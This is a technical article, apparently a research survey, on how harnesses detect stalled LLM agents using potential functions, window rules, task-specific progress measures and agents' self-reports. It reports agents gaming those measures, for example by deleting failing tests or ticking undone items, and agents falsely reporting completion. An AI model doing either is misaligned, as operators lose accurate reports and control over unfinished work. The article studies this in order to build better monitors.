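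A larger *d* gives a smaller bound but requires faster progress, since the agent has to reduce the potential by an average of at least *d*/*W* per step. The operator should also set *d* above the measurement's random variation, or a reading that is low by chance will count as a new low.

### Two rules that look similar

If a monitor only requires the potential to fall from one step to the next at least once every *W* steps, without comparing it with the best value so far, an agent can satisfy the rule forever by repeatedly breaking something and repairing it. In the example above, the potential drops from 10 to 9 at steps 11, 13, 15 and 17, so a monitor using this rule with any window longer than one step would never detect that the agent is just toggling the file.

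Another alternative, which does force an end, is to require the potential to be lower at the end of every window of *W* steps than at its start. This is stricter than the window rule, which accepts a lower value anywhere in the window. The two rules differ when a window closes while the agent is partway through a change that temporarily raises the potential. Suppose *W* is 8, and 12 tests fail at the start and 9 at step 5. The agent then begins to replace a library, so 15 tests fail at step 8 but only 4 at step 11. The stricter rule raises an alarm at step 8, because 15 is more than 12. The window rule raises no alarm, because after the low at step 5 the agent has until step 13 to reach a new one, and it does so at step 11. The stricter rule also has to store the last *W* values instead of one.

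Engineers who design machine controllers use a condition much like the stricter rule. They work with Lyapunov functions, which assign each state of a system a number that is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) presents the basic theorem. If the number falls at every time step until the system is at rest, then a system that starts close enough to the resting state stays near it and approaches it over time.

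In *Control of discrete-time nonlinear systems via finite-step control Lyapunov functions*, Noroozi, Geiselhart and colleagues (2019) require the potential to fall over every *M* time steps rather than at every step. A potential of *V* now must be at most α(*V*) after *M* steps, where α is a function whose output is always smaller than its input, such as "multiply by 0.9". The potential may rise in between. They prove that the system still approaches its target. One practical motive is that when several machines share a communication channel, a controller may reach its own machine only once every *M* steps and has to send a whole sequence of commands at a time.

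A controller differs from an agent monitor in two ways. It uses a model of the machine to predict the effects of its commands and chooses ones that will make the condition hold, while a monitor can only watch. A controller also only needs to approach its target, but an agent's run has to end. A potential that loses a tenth of its value every *M* steps satisfies the condition forever without reaching zero.

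Bof and colleagues deal with the same gap in their proof of the basic theorem. A number that keeps falling but can't go below zero must approach a limit, but that limit might be above zero. They rule out a limit above zero by using the system's continuity to show that each step lowers the number by at least a fixed amount γ as long as the state stays at least a certain distance from rest. Software has no such continuity, since changing one character can break every test. The operator therefore has to impose the minimum fall *d* by hand.

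### When the agent discovers more work

The amount of work left can rise because the agent has learned something. Suppose nine tests fail, and the agent repairs a broken import. The test program can now load a file it had been skipping, which contains ten more failing tests, so the potential rises to 19. The agent has made progress, but the monitor still requires fewer than nine failures within the window. With *W* = 8, the agent would have to fix 11 tests in eight steps to avoid an alarm.

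One response is to reset *best* to 19 and restart the count. The harness can detect such a discovery because the new failures come from tests that have never run before, whereas a bad edit breaks tests that used to pass. But unlimited resets would remove the guarantee, because an agent that writes a new failing test each time it fixes an old one would trigger a reset every time and could run forever.

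The guarantee still holds if the operator allows at most *R* resets per run. The resets divide the run into at most *R* + 1 stretches, and a stretch that starts with potential *V* lasts at most (*V* + 1) · *W* steps. If the potential never exceeds *M* at the start of a stretch, the run ends or the monitor raises an alarm within (*R* + 1) · (*M* + 1) · *W* steps. For example, with two resets, a maximum of 20 failing tests and a window of 8, the limit is 504 steps.

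*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) obtains the same factor of *R* + 1 for a different kind of reset. Its harness divides a job into stages, each with a worker, a checker that the worker can't edit and a limit on the number of attempts. A failure in a late stage can send work back to an earlier, finished stage. Each such repair restores the attempts that the earlier work had used up. The proof that the job still ends compares the number of repairs left first and the number of attempts left second, so attempts may go up as long as repairs go down. The total number of attempts is at most *R* + 1 times the sum of the stages' limits, where *R* is the number of repairs allowed, so three stages with four attempts each and two repairs can use at most 36.

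All the stages have to share one repair allowance. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if each stage had its own allowance, two stages could keep repairing each other forever while both counters still showed repairs remaining. The same problem arises when an operator gives each subtask its own supply of resets and lets one subtask replenish another's.

### Ordered pairs

The potential can also be a pair of numbers. Suppose the test program can't load three of the test files yet. The potential could be the number of unloaded files followed by the number of known failures, starting at (3, 12). The monitor compares pairs in dictionary order. The pair with fewer unloaded files is lower, and if those are equal, the pair with fewer failures is lower. When the agent gets a file to load, the potential might go from (3, 9) to (2, 19), which is a new low. The same algorithm works without special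 treatment for newly discovered failures.

Li and colleagues discuss a loop that repeatedly subtracts *y* from *x* and then adds 1 to *y*, until *x* is no longer positive. If *x* starts at 5 and *y* at −3, the successive values of *x* are 5, 8, 10, 11, 11, 10, 8, 5, 1 and −4. A monitor that watched only *x* would need a window of at least 8 passes, and a longer one if *y* started lower. The loop is easier to understand using a pair of numbers that falls on every pass, where the second number counts only if the first is unchanged. The first number is 1 − *y* while *y* is zero or negative, and 0 after that. The second is *x*. While the first number is falling, *x* may rise. Once *y* is positive, the first number stays at 0 and *x* falls on every pass.

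When the potential is a pair of whole numbers, the window rule still forces every run to end or raise an alarm. A run that did neither would produce an endless series of new lows. The first number can fall only finitely many times, so it would eventually stay the same. The second number would then have to fall forever, which is impossible for a whole number that can't go below zero.

But this argument doesn't limit how long the run might take. A file might contain ten failing tests or ten thousand when it loads, and the starting value (3, 12) doesn't cap the number. For any fixed number of steps, some run can last longer without raising an alarm and still end eventually. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue, for their own harness, that an operator needs a numerical limit before authorising a run, not just the knowledge that it will eventually stop. A separate cap on steps or money can provide that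 limit.

A ceiling on the second number restores the bound. Turing used one too, in what he called a "less highbrow" version of his measure, the single whole number 2⁸⁰(*n* − *r*) + 2⁴⁰(*r* − *s*) + *k*. The powers of two are large enough that no part can overflow into the next. They suit a machine that stores numbers in 40 binary digits, as the Manchester Mark 1 did, and Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, argues that Turing had that machine in mind. In the same way, if no more than 999 tests can fail, the pair (3, 12) becomes 3 · 1,000 + 12 = 3,012. With a window of 8, the bound is 3,013 · 8 = 24,104 steps. That is far too many to serve as a budget, but the alarm still comes eight steps after the last new low, with or without a bound on the total.

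Dictionary order is safe only if the number of entries is fixed. The Tel Aviv slides give the endless sequence 10, 010, 0010 and so on, where each string comes before the previous one in dictionary order. An agent that divides its plan into milestones could produce the same pattern. Suppose the potential lists the number of open items in each milestone, and the agent marks its one open item as finished but actually moves it to a new milestone at the end. The list goes from (1) to (0, 1) to (0, 0, 1), and each move lowers the potential to a new minimum.

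### Reaching zero without succeeding

The rule guarantees that a run ends or raises an alarm, but the run can still end badly. An agent that replies "I can't fix this" at the first step satisfies the rule. An agent can also make steady progress towards a dead end, for example by fixing 11 tests with a design that makes the twelfth impossible to pass. The monitor detects this only when the potential stops reaching new lows.

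Even a potential of zero doesn't prove success, because an agent can bring the number of failures to zero in one step by deleting the 12 failing tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it examines is absent, and they found 47 such checks in their own code, which they had already reviewed and released. In separate proofs, they show that their harness terminates and that it never reports a job as done without a checker's approval at every stage. The second proof doesn't establish that the approvals are correct, because that depends on the checker.

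## How is a measure of progress chosen for an agent?

The window rule accepts any whole-number potential that can't go below zero, even a useless one. Suppose an operator caps a run at 200 steps and uses the number of steps left as the potential. It falls by one at every step, so every step sets a new low and the monitor never raises an alarm. A stalled run continues to the cap, as it would have without a monitor. The number of steps left falls at the same rate whether the agent is repairing tests or repeating the same command, so it carries no information about the task.

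### What the measure needs

A useful measure has to meet five requirements:

- The monitor can compute it from state that the agent doesn't control, such as the results of tests that the harness runs itself.
- It has a floor, and it can't approach that floor in ever smaller steps.
- It falls when the agent does real work, often enough to fit within the window.
- It costs much less to compute than the wasted steps it is meant to save.
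- The agent can't easily lower it without doing the work.

A measure that looks sensible can stay constant while the agent makes progress. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a system that builds and repairs software, with a stall detector that stopped a repair if failed attempts kept reporting the same identifiers. For one class of failure, the identifier was the name of the failing check, which was the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. The detector therefore stopped every such repair on its third round. In one run, all six components worked at the peak, but only three worked at the end. The component furthest along had gone from crashing before any test could run to failing five tests, then two, each of which needed only one missing dictionary key.

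Shaikh and colleagues conclude from this and other incidents that a monitor should act only on evidence that can change, that belongs to the thing it is meant to measure, and that comes out the same under the same conditions. In another of their incidents, the evidence failed the second requirement. A test expected one event in a log but found three, because the log still held events from earlier attempts. No change to the code could make the test pass, so a count of failing tests could never have reached zero. Their evidence comes from one system, and its own developers diagnosed the failures, but they confirmed many of the causes by undoing the fix and reproducing the failure.

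Tests that pass or fail at random violate the third condition and can make the window rule raise false alarms. Suppose nine tests fail, and one of them happens to pass once. The monitor records a best value of eight. If that test then fails again and the agent fixes another, the count returns to eight. Since eight isn't a new low, the monitor may raise an alarm even though the agent has made progress.

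An operator can check most of this before using a measure by replaying traces of successful runs to see whether the number falls and how much time passes between drops.

### Tests, checklists and task graphs

For the agent with 12 failing tests, the number of failures meets the requirements fairly well. The harness can run the tests, the count can't fall below zero, and most real repairs lower it. But a test program that crashes before running anything may report no failed tests. If the monitor records that as zero, the lowest possible value, no later repair can improve on it. The potential should therefore be the number of known tests that haven't passed, so that a test that never ran counts as failing.

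The number of failing tests measures progress only as finely as the test suite divides the job. If one large test covers the whole job, the number stays at 1 until the end, and the window for detecting a stall has to be as long as the job.

A checklist extends the same idea to tasks without tests, such as writing a report that must contain a summary, a table of costs and a source for every figure. The checklist's reliability depends on what ticks the items. An item that a program can check, such as whether the table exists, works like a test. If the agent ticks the items itself, the potential becomes a form of self-report. A second model can tick them instead, but this requires extra calls and the second model makes mistakes of its own.

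Larger jobs often come with a task graph, in which each node is a subtask and the links show which subtasks must finish before others can start. The number of unfinished nodes is easy to count and can't fall below zero. But nodes vary in size, and the window has to be long enough for the largest one. Finished nodes can also reopen. In one incident that Shaikh and colleagues describe, two components caused a failure but the system reopened five, three of which had been working until the agents tried to repair them. The window rule allows such a rise, but the agent then has to redo the reopened work and finish something new before the window runs out. If the agent can edit the graph, it can also lower the count by deleting or merging nodes, so the operator should either prevent it from editing the graph or have the harness approve each change.

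### New states and new information

An exploring agent has no list of outstanding items, but a monitor can still count what the agent has found. *VLAA-GUI* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer through its screen, compares each screen with recent ones and makes the agent change its strategy when the same screen appears three times. It compares what the computer displayed rather than what the agent wrote about it.

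Shaikh and colleagues' system identifies a file by a fingerprint of its contents, so rereading a file counts as new information only if the file has changed. They adopted this method after an earlier version treated an agent as wandering when it was rereading files to check its own edits.

Novelty can serve as a potential only if the total amount to be found is known. In a code base of 500 files, the potential can be the number of unread files. With a window of 8 steps, the run is then guaranteed to end or trigger an alarm within 501 · 8 = 4,008 steps, but the agent can use nearly all of those steps to read files without repairing anything. The open web has no total to subtract from, so the potential has no lower bound.

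A language model that judges novelty can also mistake it for progress. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a GPT-5.4 model to give each turn after the first a stagnation score from 0 to 1. The prompt reasonably defines stagnation as repeating failed strategies without meaningful progress. But it reserves the best score, 0.0, for a completely new direction, and gives 0.2 to a turn that builds on earlier observations with a clearly different approach. An agent that tries an unrelated idea every turn could therefore score better than one that follows up a good lead.

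### Change between successive outputs

When an agent keeps revising one piece of text, a monitor can measure how much each draft differs from the last. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* does this for a writer model and a critic model that answer questions together. A small separate model converts each draft to a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two drafts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. The loop stops when two consecutive distances are below 0.06, or after six rounds.

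In one example, the drafts grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and then 162, while the distances fell from 0.144 to 0.027 and then 0.007. The rule stopped the loop at the fourth round. The last draft was almost 50% longer than the one before, but it meant nearly the same thing and scored slightly lower for quality.

Only the six-round cap guarantees that the loop ends, since the paper no longer claims that drafts must converge. Nobody has shown that a language model's revisions shrink the distance between drafts by a fixed factor, and the same request can produce different text each time. In the experiments, the distance fell on average, but it fell at every round in only about 5% of cases.

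On 60 test questions, the stopping rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable change in quality. Simpler policies in the same experiment used even fewer. Always stopping after three rounds saved 53%, also with no detectable loss in quality, and returning the first draft saved 86% and had the highest average quality of any practical policy. The questions were short and the first answer was often good enough, so they weren't much of a test of iteration. With a quality judge added, the rule used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, with no gain in quality.

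A small distance between successive answers can mean that the writer has finished or that it is stuck. A large distance doesn't show progress either, since a writer that alternates between "yes" and "no" changes its answer a great deal. A small distance is therefore a reasonable signal that further rounds will change little, but the distance doesn't measure how much work is left.

Debugging has a similar problem with error messages. *CUDABeaver* (2026) tests models on repairing programs for Nvidia's graphics chips, with five attempts at each. One of its stagnation signals detects the same error on several consecutive attempts, and another detects an error type that keeps changing. When the study tightened the thresholds for these signals, they flagged every failing task for every model. This is unsurprising because after two failed attempts, the error has usually either stayed the same or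 changed. The figures cover only failed tasks, so they don't show how many successful repairs the signals would have interrupted.

### Learned estimates of the remaining work

A trained model can estimate how far an agent is from its goal, which is useful when nothing in the task is easy to count. But the estimated distance may keep falling even when nothing in the environment is changing.

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) studied this in simulated tasks where an agent pushes a block into position. The agent uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) rather than a language model. The JEPA turns each image into a list of numbers and predicts the list that will follow a short burst of actions. A planner searches for five bursts whose predicted results come closest to the list for an image of the goal. The agent carries out the first burst, then plans again from the new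 image. The distance to the goal's list, which the planner tries to minimize, is in effect a learned potential.

Lee and colleagues replayed the runs in the simulator to find the block's actual position. They labelled a run stalled if the block moved less than 5 pixels and turned less than 5 degrees between the 20th and 30th planning steps. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of failures were stalls. During stalls in four settings that they examined closely, the model predicted that each burst would lower the cost by 0.030 to 0.095, but the cost did not fall. For a T-shaped block, the predicted reduction from one burst was 0.030, more than the cost that typically remained at the end of a successful run (0.021).

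The prediction led the planner back to nearly the same plan each time. The agent moved out and back, leaving everything as it was, and the planner started its next search from its previous plan. A planner that searched at random produced new plans and kept the agent moving, but in three of these settings the block still did not move in 90–99% of the failures. A monitor that checked for repeated actions would have missed those runs.

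The stalls above suggest computing the potential from what the agent observes after acting, not from what the model predicted beforehand. The observed cost stayed flat in those stalls, so a window on it would have run out. But even the observed cost would be unreliable in two other kinds of failure in the study. When the block was red, a colour the model hadn't seen in training, the model's numbers lost much of the information about the block's angle, so turning it the right way made little difference to the cost. In a maze, many of the idle agents could have moved closer to the goal, but none of the simple moves tested would have lowered the cost. The potential didn't measure progress correctly in the maze, and a monitor that relied on it would have flagged agents for taking the right path.

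Lee and colleagues' main remedy is a memory of the model's errors during the current run. If the planner considers a burst it has already tried from the same state, the memory corrects the prediction to match what actually happened, so the burst no longer looks like progress. Together with extra training on the planner's own runs, this raised success with the T-shaped block from 53.3% to 78.7%, but success with the red block stayed at 11.3%.

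The table compares the candidates. The last column lists ways to lower the number without doing the work.

| Candidate | Floor | Falls with real work? | Cost | Cheap ways to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that haven't passed | Zero | Usually, but not during investigation | One test run per reading | Delete tests, or write code that passes only those tests |
| Unmet checklist items | Zero | If the items match the task | Low for a program, higher for a model | Tick items that aren't done |
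| Unfinished nodes of a task graph | Zero | Only when a whole node is finished | Very low | Edit the graph or mark nodes finished |
| Unvisited states or unread files | Zero, if the total is known | Sometimes | Very low | Wander |
| Change between drafts | Zero, but zero can mean stuck | Not reliably | Low | Repeat the last draft |
| Learned estimate of remaining work | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | One model call or more | Find inputs the model misjudges |
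| Remaining budget | Zero | Falls regardless | None | Do nothing |

### Why going in circles should earn nothing

Researchers who train agents by trial and error faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. They often added small rewards for progress because the real reward came too rarely for an agent to learn from. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts the case of a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start.

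Their solution is to give credit only for differences in a potential. Let Φ(*s*) be a number that is higher in better states. For a move from state *s* to state *s*′, the extra reward is

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding *F* never changes which behaviour is best. With γ = 1 it is easy to see why a circle earns nothing. Over a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *sₙ*, the total is

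[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*sₙ*₋₁)] = Φ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s*₀),

because every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the path returns to its start, the two remaining terms are equal and the total is zero.

For a potential *V* that measures remaining work, we can set Φ = −*V*, so the credit for a step is the amount by which *V* falls. The agent that kept toggling a configuration file sent the number of failing tests from 9 to 10 and back four times. A rule that credits every fall and ignores every rise would give it four points, and more for as long as the toggling continued. The difference rule also subtracts the four rises, so the total is zero.

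A monitor should use γ = 1. With γ = 0.99 and nine failing tests, an agent that does nothing gets −0.99 · 9 + 9 = 0.09 points per step. This does no harm in training, where the discounted totals balance out over the whole run, but an operator's chart would show an idle agent making progress.

None of this makes the potential itself any better. An agent that deletes all 12 failing tests still earns 12 points.

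### Confidence as a measure of progress

Diagnosis tasks have no failing tests to count. An agent looking for the cause of a server failure may have one question open until it finds the answer. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) measures progress in such tasks by how much the agent's stated confidence changes. Its system, *PoS*, has the agent keep a written record of what it believes about the world, with a confidence for each inference, and a list of gaps, which are things it still has to find out or do.

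A step's score is half the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's confidence in each theory, and the step counts as progress if the score exceeds 0.30. Suppose the agent lowers its confidence in a database fault from 0.7 to 0.3 and raises its confidence in a memory fault from 0.2 to 0.5. The score is (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35, so the step counts. Changes in both directions count because evidence against a theory is useful too.

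But this isn't a difference of potentials. If the agent changes its mind back at the next step, it gets another 0.35, and it can alternate forever. Luo and colleagues deal with this by adding two further measures. Over the last eight steps, *PoS* computes:

- *P*, the fraction of the gaps open at the start of the window that stayed open throughout it;
- *S*, the fraction of steps without progress;
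- *R*, how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier state.

It reports that the agent is trapped when *P* multiplied by the larger of *S* and *R* reaches 0.75. It computes *P* separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the larger value. If every gap has stayed open, six steps without progress out of eight are enough to reach the threshold. An agent that keeps going back and forth may have *S* = 0, but its *R* will be high.

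*PoS* then sorts the trap into one of three patterns. In a static trap, the agent's picture of the world hardly changes. In a cycle, it keeps returning to earlier states. In drift, it changes, but not in the part that matters for the gap the agent is working on. The mix of patterns varied a lot between benchmarks. Cycles were the most common in simulated household tasks, where an agent can pick up an object and put it back. Static traps made up 78% of traps in medical diagnosis, and drift made up 56% of traps in diagnosing faults in computer services.

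Removing trap detection and the recovery advice that follows it lowered accuracy on the service faults by 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. This is decent evidence that the whole mechanism helps, but not that the alarms were correct. The system detected traps in 74% of these runs with Kimi-K3 and 53% with GLM-5.3, and Kimi-K3 was slightly more accurate. With a third model, *PoS* used about five times as many tokens as an agent that kept its full history, although most of its tokens went to maintaining and checking the record.

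The agent supplies the confidences, and the component that checks them against the evidence runs on the same model. An agent that overstated every change in its confidence would appear to be making progress, so the measure is weak on trusted state.

### When useful work changes no count

One of Luo and colleagues' cases shows why debugging still needs a measure like this. Requests to an inventory service were slow. The agent couldn't tell whether they were waiting for a database or taking too long inside the service's own program, and further log searches didn't help. *PoS* detected a static trap and prompted the agent to look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. The agent found it in the processor readings and diagnosed the problem correctly. A count of solved problems would have stayed at zero through good and bad steps alike.

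One response is to watch several measures and restart the window when any of them reaches a new low. If the potentials start at *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, they can reach at most *V*₁ + *V*₂ + … new lows in total, so the run is still guaranteed to end or trigger an alarm within (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + 1) · *W* steps. With 12 failing tests, 30 relevant files to read and a window of 8, the limit rises from 104 steps to 344. However, an agent can now avoid an alarm by lowering only the easiest measure. In this example, it can do so for 240 steps by reading one new file at the end of each window.

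The way the monitor combines its measures matters as much as the choice of measures. Luo and colleagues considered taking the geometric mean of *P*, *S* and *R*, but it is zero whenever any of the three is zero, so it would miss an agent that never repeats itself but makes no progress. Taking the largest of the three would raise an alarm merely because a task is unfinished. Multiplying *P* by the larger of *S* and *R* avoids both errors.

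Another reply is to give credit for ruling things out. *ATOBench* (2026), which tests agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, uses a broad version of this, instructing the agent to treat several actions as a stall if they added no new routes, findings, rejected hypotheses or changes in confidence. Unlimited credit would be dangerous as a potential, because an agent can always think up another bad hypothesis and reject it. In *ATOBench* the system under attack also supplies false evidence, which could keep an agent busy with new routes and changes in confidence indefinitely.

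Capping the number of hypotheses that can earn credit solves this. Suppose the operator, or a planning step at the start, fixes a list of five possible causes, and the potential is the number of failing tests plus the number of causes still open. The potential starts at 17, so with a window of 8 the limit is 18 · 8 = 144 steps. The credit for hypotheses adds at most 40 steps. If the agent reopens a cause it had ruled out, the potential goes back up, so ruling it out again earns no extra credit. Before counting a cause as ruled out, the monitor should also require an observation that would have come out differently if the cause had been real, like the processor readings in the inventory case. Deciding whether an observation meets that standard will often take a person or another model, which brings back some of the work that the count was supposed to avoid.

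A fixed list can also leave out the true cause. This is quite likely in open-ended research, so the operator has to allow a few additions and accept a higher limit.

### Gaming the measure

An agent games a measure when it lowers the number without doing the work the number stands for. It can do this without intending to deceive. If the harness prompts the agent to keep going until a check passes, the agent can finish by passing the check in any way, and some ways are easier than doing the task.

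Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe a deployed agent that ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop accepted a cycle if it produced new analysis. Every cycle checked this way passed, but the real-world outcomes that the analysis was supposed to improve stagnated. The behaviour reversed after the operators moved the check outside the agent's session and based it on those outcomes. This was a single anonymised deployment, which Park and Choi present only as the motivation for an experiment.

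In the experiment, an agent edited a website to attract more sign-ups. A simulator calculated the sign-ups from features of the finished site, such as its size and the number of steps in its form. The researchers checked at the start of every run that the agent had no network route to the simulator. One of the evaluators was a strong language model that read the site's files and each change to them but didn't see the sign-ups. Its instructions were to reject a change unless there was good evidence for it, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the files themselves were enough to show success, its false acceptances fell to zero. So its errors on the sign-up task came mainly from missing information rather than limited ability. These results come from a small pilot reported in a preliminary draft, and simulated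 users are easier to predict than real ones.

Code is an intermediate case, since tests measure it directly but don't cover everything. Park and Choi cite two benchmarks whose results seem to conflict on how much the incomplete coverage matters. SpecBench compared the tests an agent could see with hidden tests of the same task, and found that the gap in pass rates grew steeply with the length of the task. If that holds generally, the number of visible failures is least reliable on long runs, where a monitor is most useful. EvilGenie found that a language model reading the code was very good at spotting when an agent had cheated on the tests, and that hidden tests added little. These findings can both be true if the cheating is easy to see in the code once someone looks for it.

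The practical defences are to keep the tests and the measuring program where the agent can't edit them, and to hide some of the tests from it. The monitor can also withhold its measurement from the agent. Park and Choi tried telling the agent only whether each change had been accepted, not how many sign-ups it had gained, and the average final result was 110 sign-ups instead of 113.

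## Can an agent be trusted to report its own progress?

Every measure in the previous section takes work to set up, because someone has to decide what to count for each kind of task. Asking the agent how far it has got would be much easier, because the same question works for any task, the model already has the trace in its input, and the answer adds few tokens.

### Harnesses already take the model's word

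Most harnesses already rely on a self-report to decide when to stop. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue or stop. In normal use, 13 read a signal that the model produces and three compute the decision in ordinary code. CrewAI's documentation didn't make clear which method it uses. Most of the 13 use one of the two signals described earlier, a reply without a tool call (as in the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK) or a call to a finishing tool (as in smolagents). Others, such as CAMEL, look for a fixed phrase in the model's text.

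Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks by hand, so 13 out of 17 isn't an estimate for all agent software. They also read the source code of five products that contain agents. One of these, the coding agent OpenHands, marks a run as finished when the model replies with text and no tool call, although it has a separate "stuck" status. An agent that replies this way halfway through a job is therefore recorded as having completed it.

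An agent can report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. In one run on a telecom task, the connection had to reach at least 200 Mbps, but it measured 27.5 Mbps when the model signalled that it was done and the harness stopped. In the same set of tasks, where the model's own signal ends the run, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30. Some of those zeros may have had causes other than a false claim of completion.

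### Naming the stage in every reply

Wang and colleagues tested reports throughout the run, not only at the end. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with tools serves a simulated customer, and told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages:

1. It is still gathering information.
2. It is about to act but has changed nothing yet.
3. It has changed something, but the task isn't finished.
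4. Nothing remains to be done.

To find the true stage, a program replays the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reads the resulting state, without using the tag. The task is complete if the state meets all the benchmark's conditions for success. In 20 tasks, the agent must also have transferred the customer to a human. The environment's state doesn't distinguish the first two stages, so the scoring accepts either tag before the agent acts.

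Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them left out the tag about 90% of the time or more. The table shows how often the other seven named the right stage.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
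| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were reliable at the start and end of a task but nearly always wrong in the middle. GPT-6 Astra was always right in the middle but wrong about half the time once the task was complete. Claude Opus 5 resembled Astra and was right 94.7% of the time mid-task and 63.6% at completion, though Wang and colleagues scored it on 106 of the 114 tasks.

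Most of the mid-task errors understated progress. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the readable wrong tags were for a stage before the agent had changed anything, and the rest marked the task complete too early. Errors also clustered within runs. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, every mid-task report was wrong in about two-thirds of the runs that had at least two, so averaging several reports from one run wouldn't make a monitor much more accurate.

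Even perfect tags would make a coarse potential, because the third stage covers everything between the agent's first change and its last.

### The strict scores of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra first scored 0% at every stage because it wrapped all 1,091 of its replies in JSON, and the parser accepted a tag only at the very end of a plain message. The table shows the scores after the wrapper was removed. GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped 35% of its replies in JSON, and removing the wrapper raised its mid-task score from 28.6% to 42.3%. A harness with the strict parser would have received no usable report from Astra, even though every mid-task tag was correct.

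Whenever Astra misreported its progress after completing a task, it named an earlier stage. Of the 135 messages it sent after the task was complete, 18 followed a transfer to a human and another 42 came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved. Astra reported completion in none of these 60 messages, but it was right in 65 of the other 75. It seems to wait for the customer's confirmation, which is sensible in customer support but late by the environment's standard. Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by keywords such as "fixed" and "thanks", and they don't claim that caution caused the errors.

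### Reports at scripted points

Wang and colleagues couldn't choose when a report was due in real conversations, so they also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Each script supplies the whole conversation up to a chosen point, including the agent's turns, so the right answer is fixed before the model replies.

In one task, the model must move a meeting and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, it should reply with a message that includes the tag for unfinished work. It can fail by omitting or garbling the tag, naming the wrong stage, or calling the notification tool instead of reporting.

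Six of the seven models reported their progress significantly more accurately at the end of the task than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was correct 97.9% of the time at the end and 2.9% after the first of two steps. GPT-5.5 showed no clear gap, because it was correct only 35–58% of the time at every stage. Claude Opus 5, tested later, was correct 98.8% of the time at the end, so its weakness at completion in τ²-bench doesn't carry over to every setting.

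In most StageIF failures, the agent omitted the tag or made a tool call instead of reporting, and only a few failures were wrong tags. An agent that skips the report and notifies the participants has probably understood the task. The low scores therefore reflect the models' understanding of the task less than how often a harness that needs the tag would not receive it.

### Simple remedies

Stating the true stage in the prompt made little difference. In the six models with a significant gap, it could have closed at most a sixth of that gap, which also suggests that not knowing the stage wasn't the main problem in StageIF. A reminder placed just before the reply raised accuracy by at most 9.3 points. Turning on extended reasoning changed four models' mid-task scores by −12.5 to +7.5 points, compared with gaps of 52 to 88 points.

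When the tag was missing, asking the model separately which stage the task had reached produced the right answer to 98% of 2,654 questions, although the right answer was always that the agent still needed information. When the model had wrongly reported completion, it did so again in all 820 follow-ups. Deleting the earlier wrong tag from the record raised the share of correct answers to no more than 0.6% for any model.

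An agent's reports can also change when the task stays the same. When Wang and colleagues removed the tool for an unfinished step and added a note that another system would handle it, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. A model may have interpreted "completed" as "nothing is left for me to do", which is reasonable but could lead a harness to close an unfinished task.

A further experiment ran eight models on the tasks under different stopping rules. When the harness ended the run at any message without a tag, the models completed 40.8% of tasks. When it ended the run at a reply without a tool call, they completed 53.8%. Missing tags ended 22.7% of the runs under the first rule, and false claims of completion ended only 1.6%. With a harness that tracked the state of the task, the models completed 81.1%, but only 40.8% when its instruction to continue didn't let them fill in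 missing details with defaults. Since one sentence in that instruction can make so much difference, the experiment compares whole configurations and doesn't show which stopping rule is best.

The study has other limits. Each score applies to a model with particular settings, and Astra and Gemini ran at their lowest reasoning effort, so the table isn't a ranking of models. The researchers added the tag themselves, and few harnesses use anything like it. The conversation length and available actions also change with the stage of a task, so the results don't show which of the three makes reports worse. The study also doesn't show that wrong tags on τ²-bench caused any task to fail.

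### Can the agent still finish?

A model can also estimate whether it can still finish within its budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, web-style search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse business. They then replayed each run, one turn at a time, to the model that produced it. At every turn except the last, the model had to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible.

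The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, over 70% of the answers were still "feasible" after 60% of the budget had been used. On the search questions, three of the five models detected essentially none of the failures.

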